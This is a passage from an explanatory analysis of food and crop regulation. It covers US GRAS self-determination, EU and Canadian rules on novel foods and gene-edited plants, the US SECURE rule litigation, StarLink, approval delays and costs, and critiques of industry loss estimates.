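In the United States, a company can decide for itself that a new ingredient needs no approval. Under a 1958 law, a food additive requires the FDA's permission unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use, a status known as GRAS. Companies can base this status on common use in food before 1958, so American law also has a fixed date. But an ingredient with no such history can qualify on scientific evidence, and the company may judge that evidence itself. The company can choose whether to notify the FDA, which responds by saying whether it has questions.

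American law merges two decisions that European law keeps separate, whether a food needs approval and whether it is safe. A European company may conclude that its food is not novel, but it can't authorise a novel food by finding it safe. An American company that finds its ingredient generally recognised as safe has made both decisions, and the FDA may never learn that the ingredient exists.

Critics focus on that secrecy and on who judges safety. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They reported in 2013 that every safety judgement came from an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consultancy it had chosen, or a panel picked by the manufacturer or consultancy. Companies submit these notices voluntarily, so the study did not cover the judgements they kept to themselves. In 2022 several hundred people fell ill after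 eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA did not prove that the flour was the cause, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard.

Defenders of this route point out that its standard is demanding on paper. A company relying on science needs evidence of the same quality and quantity as the FDA would require for an additive, and experts must generally accept it. A company that wrongly decides its ingredient qualifies faces recalls and lawsuits. Defenders also argue that the FDA should spend its limited staff time on doubtful ingredients rather than on approving each new use of a familiar one. In 2021 a federal court in New York rejected a challenge to the FDA's rule that makes notices voluntary.

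In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to rely on their own GRAS conclusions without notifying the agency. The FDA then put a proposed rule on its agenda that would make the currently voluntary notices mandatory. Mandatory notices would let officials see what companies had decided, but would not by themselves create a system of prior approval.

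### Who should decide status

Under any workable system, companies will have to make the first judgement. European authorities publish about two status rulings a month, far too few to cover every new product, and most new products are easy cases. The weakness of the European system is that a company's own conclusion stays private unless it asks for a ruling. A short public notice giving the company's reasons, along the lines of the AI Act's register or the proposed American rule, would let rivals and inspectors find the doubtful cases before someone falls ill.

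The company should not make the final decision on whether its food is novel, because it holds the evidence and has a financial interest in the answer. Courts can be slow, and Entoma waited more than four and a half years for one to interpret a few words. National authorities are quicker, but they can disagree for years, as they did over insects. This suggests that a single authority should issue binding rulings by a deadline, publish its reasons, and hear from other sellers before it decides, which would address Bucchini's complaint.

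The Commission already has part of this power, since its rulings on particular foods are legal acts. But under Article 5 of the regulation, it can rule only on its own initiative or at a member state's request, so a company that needs one binding answer for the whole Union must first persuade the Commission or a national government to take up its case.

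## Deciding what is a genetically modified organism

A change in a single gene can make a canola plant tolerant of a weedkiller. A breeder can get that change by soaking seeds in a chemical that damages DNA and growing them until a tolerant plant appears, or by cutting the gene at a chosen point and letting the cell repair it. Under the EU's GMO law, the edited plant has needed approval and the chemically treated one has not, even if both have the same useful change. Novel food law treats L-theanine in a similar way, but a new production process is only one of its ten categories, whereas the technique determines the outcome of almost every case in GMO law.

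The EU uses a technique-based trigger, which means that whether it regulates an organism depends on how the organism was made. Canada uses a product-based trigger, which depends on the organism's traits, such as whether it tolerates a weedkiller, regardless of how it was made. The United States has tried both and is now reconsidering its approach.

### The EU definition and its exemption

The GMO definition in Directive 2001/18 covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination, the reshuffling of genes when organisms reproduce. People could still dispute what counts as natural, so the directive also lists techniques that do and do not count as genetic modification, which settles many cases. Inserting DNA that someone has assembled outside the organism always counts, while in vitro fertilisation and multiplying a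 plant's chromosomes do not.

The main entry in Annex I B, the list of exempt techniques, is the single word "mutagenesis", which means causing mutations. Breeders have done this since the first half of the twentieth century by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, growing thousands of plants and keeping the few with useful changes. Golden Promise, a barley that Scottish distillers used for decades, came from seed treated with gamma rays. The breeder could see that the plant was shorter and stiffer but not what else had changed in its DNA.

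Recital 17, in the directive's introduction, gives the reason for the exemption. The directive should not apply to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in many applications and that have "a long safety record". Like the 1997 date in novel food law, the exemption treats familiarity as evidence of safety. It also spared governments from assessing hundreds of varieties farmers were already growing.

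### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

The directive did not say whether "mutagenesis" included methods invented later. In March 2015 Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations asked the Council of State to strike down a French rule that kept all mutagenesis outside GMO law. They also wanted a ban on growing and selling herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape made by mutagenesis. They argued that newer methods could produce the same kind of plant as inserting a foreign gene, with the same risks. They said that weeds might acquire the tolerance, that farmers might then spray more, and that mutagenesis might cause unintended mutations elsewhere in the DNA. The government replied that these risks came from how farmers grew the crops, that the mutations resembled natural ones, and that breeders could remove unwanted ones by further crossing.

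The Council of State referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 25 July 2018 in *Confédération paysanne v Premier ministre*. The court first held that organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs. It reasoned that radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter DNA in ways that mating does not, that the directive's list of techniques that count is open-ended, and that Annex I B itself describes mutagenesis as a technique of genetic modification. On this reading, Golden Promise is a GMO, though an exempt one.

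The court said that the exemption, as an exception to a protective rule, had to be read strictly, and that the word "mutagenesis" alone gave no conclusive guidance on its scope. It therefore relied on recital 17 and limited the exemption to methods with a long safety record. Methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, including gene editing, had no such record, so organisms made with them needed approval, while those made with radiation or chemicals remained exempt.

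The judges gave two reasons for thinking that the newer methods might be as risky as inserting foreign genes. Directly changing a plant's own DNA can have the same effect as adding a gene, and breeders can now produce modified varieties much faster and in larger numbers. The second reason is better because more new varieties mean more chances for something to go wrong, even if each edited plant is as safe as an irradiated one. But the court took both reasons from the French court's account and did not weigh scientific evidence itself. It also invoked the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before they have proof of harm.

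Unlike the court, Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised it on the case, thought the exemption could cover new forms of mutagenesis, provided they met the annex's own condition that breeders use no recombinant nucleic acid (DNA or RNA joined together in a laboratory). That condition might have excluded much gene editing from the exemption, since breeders often use such molecules to deliver the editing tool, but the court did not base its decision on it. The court's approach also contrasts with its ruling in Entoma, the whole-insect case two years later, where it refused to let a food law's purpose override its wording.

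Scientists called the ruling "catastrophic" and "absurd", according to EU Law Analysis (2018), and some breeders cut back their plans for gene editing in Europe. The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson had been growing a cabbage edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Swedish officials had concluded that plants like it were not GMOs. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," Jansson said after the judgment, and wondered whether he had to get rid of the cabbage. The Swedish officials' decision had not protected the plant, just as national decisions on whole insects had not settled the law for the rest of the EU.

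Under the judgment, member states may still regulate exempt plants, because the directive excludes these plants without specifying what rules apply to them. The national rules must respect the free movement of goods. A variety made with radiation could in principle need approval in France but not in Spain.

The ruling will have less effect on gene-edited plants because the EU adopted a regulation in June 2026 that streamlines their approval, as Davies (2026) reported in *EU passes gene editing regulation*.

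### Cells in a dish

The 2018 judgment mentioned old and new methods but did not settle the status of those in between. Breeders had traditionally exposed whole plants or seeds to chemicals or radiation, which lawyers call in vivo mutagenesis. They can also do the same to plant cells in a dish and then grow plants from the survivors, which is in vitro mutagenesis. Both methods cause random mutations.

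In 2020 the French Council of State decided that the in vitro version was too recent for the exemption. FeedNavigator's *Top EU court removes plant gene modification technique from scope of GMO* (2023) reports that the government did not carry out the decision, and that the same organisations went back to court to ask for a financial penalty. The Council of State then asked the EU's top court whether its 2020 interpretation was correct.

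The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023) that some plants made by mutagenesis in vitro are exempt from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. According to the press release on the judgment, the exemption applies if breeders have conventionally used the same method of mutagenesis on whole plants and that use has a long safety record. The court reasoned that applying the method to cells grown in a dish does not by itself remove the exemption. A variation on an old method loses it only if the new features are likely to produce genetic changes that differ in kind or frequency from those the old method produces.

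The test is more useful than a date because it gives a reason a variation might matter. But somebody has to show what kinds of changes a method produces and how often, so an exemption meant to spare regulators from examining old techniques now requires some examination of them. The answer came eight years after the original complaint. For three of those years, French law classed a group of plants as regulated, but the government was not regulating them.

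### Canada's novel-trait rule

Canada has avoided this argument since the 1990s by regulating plants regardless of the technique used to produce them. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency requires authorisation before anyone releases a "plant with novel traits" into the environment. A plant meets this definition if it has a trait that is new to the cultivated populations of its species in Canada and it could do significant environmental harm. Health Canada assesses new foods separately.

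In the mid-1990s Canadian regulators assessed both canola that breeders had made herbicide-tolerant by chemical mutagenesis and canola made tolerant by an inserted bacterial gene. In Europe, only the canola with the inserted gene would have needed approval as a GMO. The complaint that the French farmers' union made in 2015 supports the Canadian approach. If the worry is that a herbicide-tolerant crop will pass its tolerance to weeds, the method that produced the tolerance hardly matters.

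The difficulty is deciding when a trait is new. Canola that survives a weedkiller that used to kill it clearly has a new trait, but wheat that tolerates drought slightly better is harder to classify, because breeders improve drought tolerance gradually. The developer makes the first judgement and can consult the agency. Ordinary plant breeders therefore have to consider a rule that would not affect them in Europe, and some have complained that the uncertainty discourages ambitious breeding. In 2023 the agency issued guidance to reduce the uncertainty and confirmed that gene-edited plants face the same test as other plants.

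### The American plant-pest trigger

The United States used existing laws to decide which engineered organisms to regulate, and its 1986 Coordinated Framework divided oversight of biotechnology among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) already had authority over plant pests, meaning organisms that can injure or cause disease in plants. In 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued rules, known as Part 340, that covered an engineered organism if a plant pest was the source of the DNA, the recipient or the means of delivery, or if APHIS had reason to believe the result was a plant pest.

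Nearly every engineered plant met this test at the time. Developers usually delivered new genes with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into them. Scientists remove the tumour-causing genes before they use the bacterium, so using it does not suggest that the finished plant is a pest, but it gave APHIS jurisdiction. Developers needed a permit to import a regulated plant, move it between states or plant it outdoors, though for some plants they could use a simpler notification instead. To be exempted, they had to petition APHIS and show that the plant posed no greater pest risk than an ordinary one. If APHIS agreed, it had to stop regulating the plant.

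The Coordinated Framework was supposed to regulate products according to their characteristics. But as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* explains, whether Part 340 applied often depended on how a plant was modified. A developer could avoid it by putting the same gene into the same plant with a gene gun, which fires metal particles coated with DNA into cells.

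By 2010 developers who had used no plant pest, or had left no pest DNA in the finished plant, were writing to APHIS to ask whether the rules covered them, according to *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions*. APHIS set up a procedure for these inquiries called "Am I Regulated?". The replies were status rulings, like those on novel food. In 2011, for example, APHIS told the lawn company Scotts that its herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, made with a gene gun and no pest DNA, was outside the rules. Bluegrass spreads readily, so people worried about weeds might well have wanted it assessed.

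APHIS handled 86 inquiries in the decade to 2020 and found more than 35 genome-edited plants outside its rules, usually within three to six months, according to *Genome Edited Crops Touch the Market*. It still regulated some edited organisms, and by 2017 it had authorised more than 350 permits or notifications for organisms edited with targeted cutting tools, according to the *Meeting report of the OECD conference on "Genome Editing"*. In many of these cases, *Agrobacterium* had delivered the tool. In March 2018, the agriculture secretary stated that many edited plants did not meet the criteria for regulation.

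### The SECURE rule and why a court vacated it

APHIS knew its trigger was a poor fit. In 2017 it wrote that harmful plants could "entirely escape regulation" if developers had used no plant pest to make them. *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the agency's attempts to fix this. APHIS announced a review in 2004 and proposed new rules in 2008, but withdrew them in 2015 after receiving more than 88,000 comments. A second proposal, in January 2017, drew only 203 comments, and APHIS withdrew it ten months later. Both proposals would have added noxious weeds, plants that harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment, as a reason to regulate.

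A third attempt succeeded for a while. APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2020), known as the SECURE rule, dropped the question of whether a plant pest had been involved in making the plant. APHIS would look at the new trait and how it worked. Three groups were exempt:

- Plants with a change that conventional breeding could also have produced. *Divergence and convergence in international regulatory policies regarding genome-edited food* lists the qualifying edits, which included a single-letter change to the DNA, a change left when a cell repairs a targeted cut without a template, and a gene already known in the plant's gene pool.
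- Plants that combined a species, a trait and a biochemical mechanism that APHIS had already found to pose no plant-pest risk.
- Plants that APHIS had already placed outside the old rules through "Am I Regulated?".

Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, or ask APHIS to confirm it within 120 days. Other engineered plants went through a status review, and only those that could plausibly be pests still needed permits. USDA reported that the new process took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). Maize growers welcomed the rule and wanted more streamlining. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight", and a trade body for grain companies feared objections from importing countries.

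Farming, environmental and food-safety groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato vacated the rule for two reasons. First, APHIS had argued for more than a decade that it needed to consider noxious weeds, then left them out without addressing its earlier reasons. Second, it had justified the exemption for conventional-type changes by saying that conventional breeding had caused no plant-pest concerns. It never mentioned that a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in its own files had concluded that conventionally bred crops should not be assumed to be acceptably safe.

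Donato vacated the whole SECURE rule, partly because APHIS had not explained how the court could remove only the weed-related part. But he did not find that edited plants were dangerous or that SECURE's trigger was unlawful. He held that Congress had left the treatment of weeds to the agency's discretion. He also upheld the exemption for familiar combinations of plant, trait and mechanism, because APHIS had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained, based on 30 years of reviews, why it disagreed. The agency could in theory adopt much the same rule again with better reasons.

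APHIS then returned to the old trigger. According to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted permits and "Am I Regulated?" on 8 January 2025, notifications on 7 February and petitions on 3 March. Answers and permits it had issued under SECURE stayed valid. By then at least 99 new plants had received exemptions, and Donato thought undoing them would risk chaos. The developers of two identical plants could therefore have different duties because one applied in November 2024 and the other in January 2025.

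### What the agriculture department asked in 2026

On 15 May 2026 USDA published its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026). The department said that decades of reviews had not revealed a distinct set of risks in engineered plants and microorganisms. It asked the public whether engineered and conventional organisms differed materially in plant-pest risk and, if not, whether APHIS should go on distinguishing between them.

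The other questions were more practical. The department asked what had worked and what had cost too much under SECURE and under the restored rules, whether either had burdened small developers disproportionately, and how to oversee field trials. It also asked whether it could regulate modified organisms under Part 330, the general rules on moving plant pests and soil, and how that would affect trade. Genetic engineering by itself might then no longer trigger any requirements.

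None of the eight questions mentioned noxious weeds, although their absence from the SECURE rule was one of the two reasons the court had vacated that rule. In its response, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America (WSSA) urged APHIS to keep risk-based oversight under Part 340. The society opposed moving oversight to Part 330 until the office in charge of that part had a transparent, science-based framework comparable to the existing one.

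On 8 June, before comments closed on 30 June, APHIS sent an interim rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The government's published plans for the rule included exemptions for plants and microbes that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already regulates, and for products that APHIS had previously reviewed and released. The old procedure was still in use in November, when APHIS announced a petition to release a new engineered maize, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*.

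### Choosing between technique and product

The table shows how the rules apply to canola with a new tolerance to a weedkiller. It leaves out food and pesticide rules and, in the EU column, the 2026 regulation on NGT plants.

| How the breeder made it | EU after 2018 | Canada | US plant-pest trigger | US SECURE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical treatment of seeds | Exempt, though member states may add rules | Assessment if the trait is new and potentially harmful | Outside | Outside |
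| A single-letter edit that leaves no pest DNA | Approval | Same test | Usually outside | Exempt |
| A bacterial gene delivered by *Agrobacterium* | Approval | Same test | Permit or notification until a petition succeeds | Review, unless APHIS had cleared the same combination |
| The same gene delivered by gene gun | Approval | Same test | Outside if no pest DNA is involved | Review, unless APHIS had cleared the same combination |

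Supporters of a technique-based trigger can point out that a developer knows from the start which technique it used, while a new plant's effects in a field may be unknown until somebody tests it. Regulators can therefore use the technique to choose which plants to review before they know what to look for. The 2002 academy study took this view, and called genetic engineering a useful and justifiable trigger because there was no scientific basis for exempting engineered plants from at least an initial review.

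That is a good argument for an initial review, but a weaker one for requiring full approval of everything that isn't exempt. It also applies to radiation, which causes random mutations in a plant's DNA. A list of techniques also goes out of date, and a rule based on one can become impossible to enforce. EU applicants must supply a detection method, but an inspector who finds a single changed DNA letter in a sack of imported rapeseed may still be unable to tell whether it came from gene editing, a chemical or a chance mutation.

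A product-based trigger depends on a plant's traits, which determine whether it is harmful. In 1970 American officials withdrew the conventionally bred Lenape potato because it contained too much of the natural toxins found in green potatoes. A technique-based trigger would have missed it. But to catch such plants, regulators have to monitor all plant breeding, and developers have to judge whether a trait is new and possibly harmful before anyone has assessed it. That judgement is harder to check than a laboratory record of the technique used.

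The plant-pest trigger is the weakest trigger. Its advantages were that it relied on an easily established fact and on powers the department already had. For twenty years it covered most of the plants that people wanted to regulate, but only because developers happened to use the same bacterium to deliver genes into them. Once developers had another way to deliver genes, they could avoid regulation without changing what they sold.

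A regulator could combine the approaches, using the technique to decide which developers must notify it and the trait to decide which plants need a full assessment. SECURE did roughly this for plants that were not exempt, and its quick reviews suggest that the initial review need not take long. The exemptions were the contested part because developers could use them without telling anyone.

### StarLink and approval for a single use

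Even when everyone agrees that a plant needs approval, the conditions of the approval can fail. StarLink was a maize that produced Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills certain caterpillars. In the United States, the EPA regulates pesticides, including those that plants make. Cry9C broke down more slowly in heat and digestion than similar proteins, a trait of some food allergens, so in 1998 the EPA approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food. The company had to tell growers about the restriction and have them plant a strip of other maize around their fields and keep that grain out of food too.

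In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells from an American supermarket. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and other companies later recalled some 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on about 350,000 acres that year, less than 0.5 per cent of the country's maize.

Such a small crop spread so far because American maize is a bulk commodity. Farmers sell their harvest to a local grain elevator, which stores it with their neighbours' and sells it on to feedlots, exporters and food mills. StarLink kernels look like any others. If one truckload goes into a bin with 199 truckloads of ordinary maize, the mixture is half a per cent StarLink. The permitted level in food was zero, so none of that mixture could lawfully be used in food. Pollen also blew into neighbouring fields, so a farmer who had never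 bought StarLink could harvest some.

The people who had to observe the restriction also had little reason to. Farmers who grow special maize for starch or popcorn keep it separate because buyers pay extra for it, but nobody paid extra to keep StarLink out of food. Some growers said nobody had told them about the restriction. The grain elevators, which did the mixing, had made no promises to the EPA and at first had no routine test for the protein.

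The company, Aventis CropScience, gave up its registration in October 2000 and tried, with the government, to buy back the harvest or divert it to feed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them, but could not rule it out. The EPA never approved the protein for food. Officials recommended testing grain for StarLink until 2008, years after farmers had stopped planting it.

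The EPA also announced in 2001 that it would no longer approve such a crop for feed alone, so a company must now meet the standard for human food even if it plans to sell only to cattle farmers. This keeps some useful feed crops off the market, including any that would be harmless if everyone followed the conditions of a feed-only approval. But the EPA had no practical way to make thousands of farmers and grain elevators follow them.

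## How long approval takes and what delay costs

StarLink was approved under conditions that nobody could enforce. More often, companies have trouble getting approval at all, and they pay staff, laboratories and lawyers while they wait. The delay may also hurt customers if the product turns out to be safe and useful. The time limits in the law are a poor guide to how long approval takes.

### Sixteen months on paper

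EFSA has nine months to assess a novel food and the Commission then has seven, for a total of 16. Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation in the European Union*, used EFSA's public records to time 292 applications made between 2018 and October 2024. Where EFSA had published an opinion, it came on average 937 days, or more than two and a half years, after the company applied. The Commission's seven months start only after that. The quickest opinion took 330 days and the slowest 2,314.

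| Stage | What the law allows | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission checks the application | "Without delay" | 114 days |
| EFSA checks that the file is complete | 30 working days to give its view | 185 days |
| EFSA assesses safety | Nine months, not counting pauses | 629 days, counting pauses |
| EFSA publishes its opinion | No limit given | 48 days |

The stages add up to slightly more than 937 days because each average covers a different set of files. A company typically waits about ten months before anyone starts to assess its food.

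Pauses explain most of the difference between the legal time limit and how long approval actually takes. When EFSA asks a company for more data, the nine-month clock stops until the company answers. If EFSA works on a file for four months, asks for a toxicity study that takes a year, and needs three more months once the study arrives, the company waits 19 months, but only seven count toward the limit.

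Le Bloch and colleagues counted an average of 2.7 data requests per file. Companies took about 130 days to answer each one, and together the answers accounted for 47 per cent of the assessment period. EFSA's own figures are similar. Afonso (2025), in *Novel foods risk assessment process & challenges*, gives an average of 222 days without the pauses for these answers and 647 with them. On average, EFSA meets its nine-month limit while the company waits 21 months. Le Bloch and colleagues found that EFSA overran the limit in about a quarter of finished files, by an average of 156 days.

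A company that applies now may wait longer than these averages, which cover only files that EFSA has finished. In October 2024 another 107 files were under assessment and 62 were waiting for the completeness check, and slow files are more likely to be among these. Le Bloch and colleagues work for FoodChain ID, which sells advice to applicants and so benefits if the process looks hard. But their timings are credible because they closely match EFSA's figures.

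Since March 2021 companies have had to notify EFSA of safety studies before starting them, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. EFSA rejected 30 applications for breaking this rule without finishing its assessment, and in most cases without starting it. The applicants waited 297 days on average to learn of the rejection. A company that reapplies can also face a six-month penalty, according to EFSA's *The novel food application process* (2025), so one missed notification can delay approval by well over a year.

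### What a GM crop costs

The most quoted figure for GM crops is $115 million, the average cost of discovering, developing and authorising one new trait between 2017 and 2022. It comes from the research firm AgbioInvestor, which surveyed BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, four of the largest developers. According to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022), the survey covered traits in major commodity crops that had approval for growing in two countries and for import in at least five. The figure is therefore the cost of launching a successful trait internationally, and no single authority is responsible for it.

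Regulation accounted for 37.6 per cent of the $115 million cost of bringing a biotech crop to market, and just over half of the 16.5 years between discovery and sale. Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) divides that regulatory share into 29 per cent of the total cost for regulatory science, which includes safety studies, and 9 per cent for registration and regulatory affairs. Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012) reported an earlier industry survey that found a cost of $136 million, with $35.1 million (about 26 per cent) spent on regulation, and a time of 13.1 years. Between the two surveys, the total cost fell by $21 million, but the regulatory part rose to about $43 million and the process became over three years longer.

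Academic estimates vary much more. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) collects more than 70 estimates from 16 countries, ranging from $73,000 to about $35 million. The lowest is the cash cost of getting one GM plant through one country's process, and the highest is the industry's regulatory cost for a launch in several markets. Other economists add the income and benefits lost while approval is pending, which can exceed the cash costs. Developers keep their actual spending confidential, so outsiders can't check the industry's averages.

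Phillips and Williams also show that approval costs can keep a product out of a country even if no official refuses it. In developing countries, getting a first GM trait in a crop approved has cost between $500,000 and $5 million per country. They estimate that a company earning $10 a hectare would be unlikely to recover even the lowest of these costs within ten years in at least 40 maize-growing countries. Companies don't apply in those countries, so the authorities there have no approval delay to report.

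Delay hurts small firms most because they have fewer other products to sell while they wait. Suppose a food start-up with nothing else to sell spends €2 million a year. If it waits 937 days for EFSA's opinion and seven more months for the Commission's draft, it will have spent more than €6 million. *The €3 Trillion Cost of Saying No* (Breakthrough Institute and Alliance for Science, 2023) cites a study for the Commission, which estimated that approval of a single gene-edited plant would cost €6 million to €20 million under the GMO rules.

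Storer, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Modernizing and harmonizing regulatory data requirements for genetically modified crops*, conclude that only a few large multinationals can afford to bring a GM trait to the world market. They work for those multinationals and their trade body, so they are admitting to an advantage over smaller rivals. The Breakthrough Institute reports that large companies filed about 77 per cent of American petitions to deregulate GM plants in 2015–2020 and 2025. This is consistent with the paper's conclusion but doesn't prove it, since large companies might file most petitions under any rules. The count also leaves out small developers who gave up before filing.

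### A salmon and a maize

In 1989 scientists in Canada injected Atlantic salmon eggs with a growth hormone gene from chinook salmon, attached to DNA from another fish, the ocean pout, that switches the gene on. The company AquaBounty expected the resulting AquAdvantage salmon to reach harvest size in half the usual time. In the United States the salmon needed FDA approval as a new animal drug, a category written for medicines.

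According to UC Davis' *Fishy business* (2016), AquaBounty opened a file with the FDA for its genetically engineered salmon in 1995 and submitted its first study in 2001. The FDA did not publish guidance on how it would regulate genetically engineered animals until 2009, the year AquaBounty submitted its last study. By the time the agency approved the salmon in November 2015, the company had spent more than $60 million.

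AquaBounty still could not sell the fish in the United States. Congress ordered the FDA to keep the salmon off the market until it had issued labelling guidelines, and the agency blocked imports in January 2016. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb lifted the block more than three years later (Gottlieb, 2019, *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.*). In 2020 a federal court told the agency to reassess the environmental risks. AquaBounty announced its first commercial-scale harvest in 2021, and its salmon sales peaked at about $2.9 million in 2022. In December 2024 the company announced that it lacked the cash to keep its last farm running and would cull the remaining fish (AquaBounty, 2024).

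Mongabay's *Campaigners celebrate as firm making first ever GMO fish ceases operations* (2024) gives two explanations for AquaBounty's failure. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against the salmon, said people did not want to eat it. Alison Van Eenennaam, an animal biotechnologist at the University of California, Davis, blamed 20 years of wrangling over lawsuits, which drained the company's money. Both explanations have some merit. The long approval left AquaBounty with heavy costs and little income, and by 2019 about 80 American companies, including Walmart and Costco, had pledged not to sell such fish. Faster approval would not have changed those companies' minds, but it might have left AquaBounty with more money to look for other buyers.

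Maize 1507, which resists certain insects, was delayed at a later stage. Its developer, Pioneer, applied in Spain in July 2001 for permission to have it grown in the EU. In August 2003 the Spanish authority found no evidence of risk, but other member states objected. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013) describes how EFSA gave a favourable opinion in January 2005. The Commission then asked for a second opinion and later a third, which confirmed the first in November 2006 and October 2008.

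The Commission did not put a draft authorisation to the committee of member states until February 2009, after Pioneer had sued. The vote produced no qualified majority for or against. The law then required the Commission to send its proposal "without delay" to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. The Commission had not done so by the end of the year, and Pioneer sued again in April 2010.

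The Commission argued that it needed time to consider its options and that ministers would probably have blocked the proposal anyway. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected both arguments in September 2013. It held that likely defeat at the next stage did not excuse the Commission from taking the current step, because otherwise the Commission could block a decision indefinitely. The directive allowed 120 days for a decision after the attempt to settle the objections ended. Even by the Commission's own count, which started with EFSA's second opinion, that period had expired in March 2007.

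In November 2013, 12 years after the application, the European Commission (2013) sent the file on 1507 maize to the Council. Agence Europe's *Commission places MON 1507 maize issue before Council* (2013) reports that the Commission would authorise the maize if ministers did not decide. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed authorisation, too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not authorise the maize. The Breakthrough Institute's 2026 article lists only one GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU, an older maize called MON810.

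Opponents had a scientific objection as well as a political one. According to a written question in the European Parliament (2013), EFSA had acknowledged that it did not consider the risks of the maize's tolerance to herbicides such as glufosinate, and Pioneer refused the Commission's request to revise its application. If that account is accurate, Pioneer bears some responsibility for the delay. But it does not explain why the Commission failed to move the application forward after the 2009 vote, when it asked EFSA for nothing more.

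### Four causes of delay

Some companies lose time because nobody can tell them which rules apply. AquaBounty worked on its file for 14 years before the FDA published its guidance, and Entoma waited more than four and a half years to learn that the old novel food law did not cover its insects. A clearer definition of the regulated class would prevent most of this delay. EFSA's averages exclude the time a company spends finding out which rules apply, because that happens before it submits an application, so the 937-day figure understates the harm caused by a vague definition.

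Once a company has applied, missing data is a bigger cause of delay for novel foods. Afonso lists the usual faults in the files, such as laboratory certificates that contradict the main text, incomplete analyses of what the food contains, and studies left out without justification. A better class definition would do little to prevent these faults, since a company can know that its food is novel and still send a poor file. Clear instructions on the evidence needed for each kind of food would help more.

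Impossible Foods, an American maker of plant-based burgers, shows how long this stage can last. In October 2019 it applied for EU approval of soy leghemoglobin, a protein it makes in GM yeast. The Breakthrough Institute and the Alliance for Science report that the authorities did not accept the application as valid until late December 2021, then immediately paused it to ask for more information. It was still on hold in July 2023.

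Queues build up when applications arrive faster than scientists can assess them. EFSA finished 22 novel food assessments in 2023 against a target of 42, while companies submitted 34 new applications. Defining the class more narrowly would shorten the queue, and so would changing the rules on what needs a new assessment. About 39 per cent of the novel food approvals between 2018 and 2023 changed an existing authorisation, for instance by adding a use. Le Bloch and colleagues point out that the Commission consults EFSA even on minor changes and on ingredients that EFSA has already assessed, though the law does not require it to consult EFSA on every application.

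Political deadlock is the hardest cause of delay to remove. Everyone agreed that maize 1507 was a GMO and needed approval, and EFSA had answered the Commission's questions three times. No definition could have changed the votes in the committee. A legislature can get round such a deadlock only by moving products out of the class, so that nobody has to vote on them, as the EU's 2026 regulation does for many gene-edited plants.

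### Who produced the loss estimates

The largest estimate of the cost of European delay is €171 billion to €335 billion a year. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, published it in October 2023 with the Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology. Both groups wanted the EU to pass and extend the Commission's proposal for looser rules on gene-edited plants.

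The estimate is based on a 2020 report by the consultancy McKinsey on what new biological technologies might be worth worldwide. The calculation adds up McKinsey's figures for the categories in which gene editing and related techniques might play some part, converts them to euros and multiplies the total by 16.5 per cent, the EU's share of the world's farming and industrial output in 2016. The top of the resulting range, taken over ten years, gives a loss of more than €3 trillion.

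Much of the €335 billion estimate falls outside the EU's rules on gene-edited plants. Up to €175 billion is for human health, mostly preventing and treating disease, and up to €38 billion is for materials, chemicals and energy. The farming part includes about €50 billion for microbes, many of them unmodified, used in soil, seed treatments and similar products. The estimate counts whole categories because McKinsey did not separate the applications that depend on gene editing. The category closest to the dispute, engineered crops and animals, accounts for €19 billion to €51 billion, and even that includes animals and ordinary GM crops.

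The comparison also assumes that Europe would get either its full share of these benefits or none of them, although the report says that industrial uses in closed facilities would probably carry on as before. It also says that the decision then before the EU directly affected only plants. The ten-year total counts the full annual benefit from the start, whereas McKinsey expected benefits on that scale between 2030 and 2040. Three years later, the Breakthrough Institute repeated the whole range as the cost of keeping the old rules for gene editing, without these qualifications.

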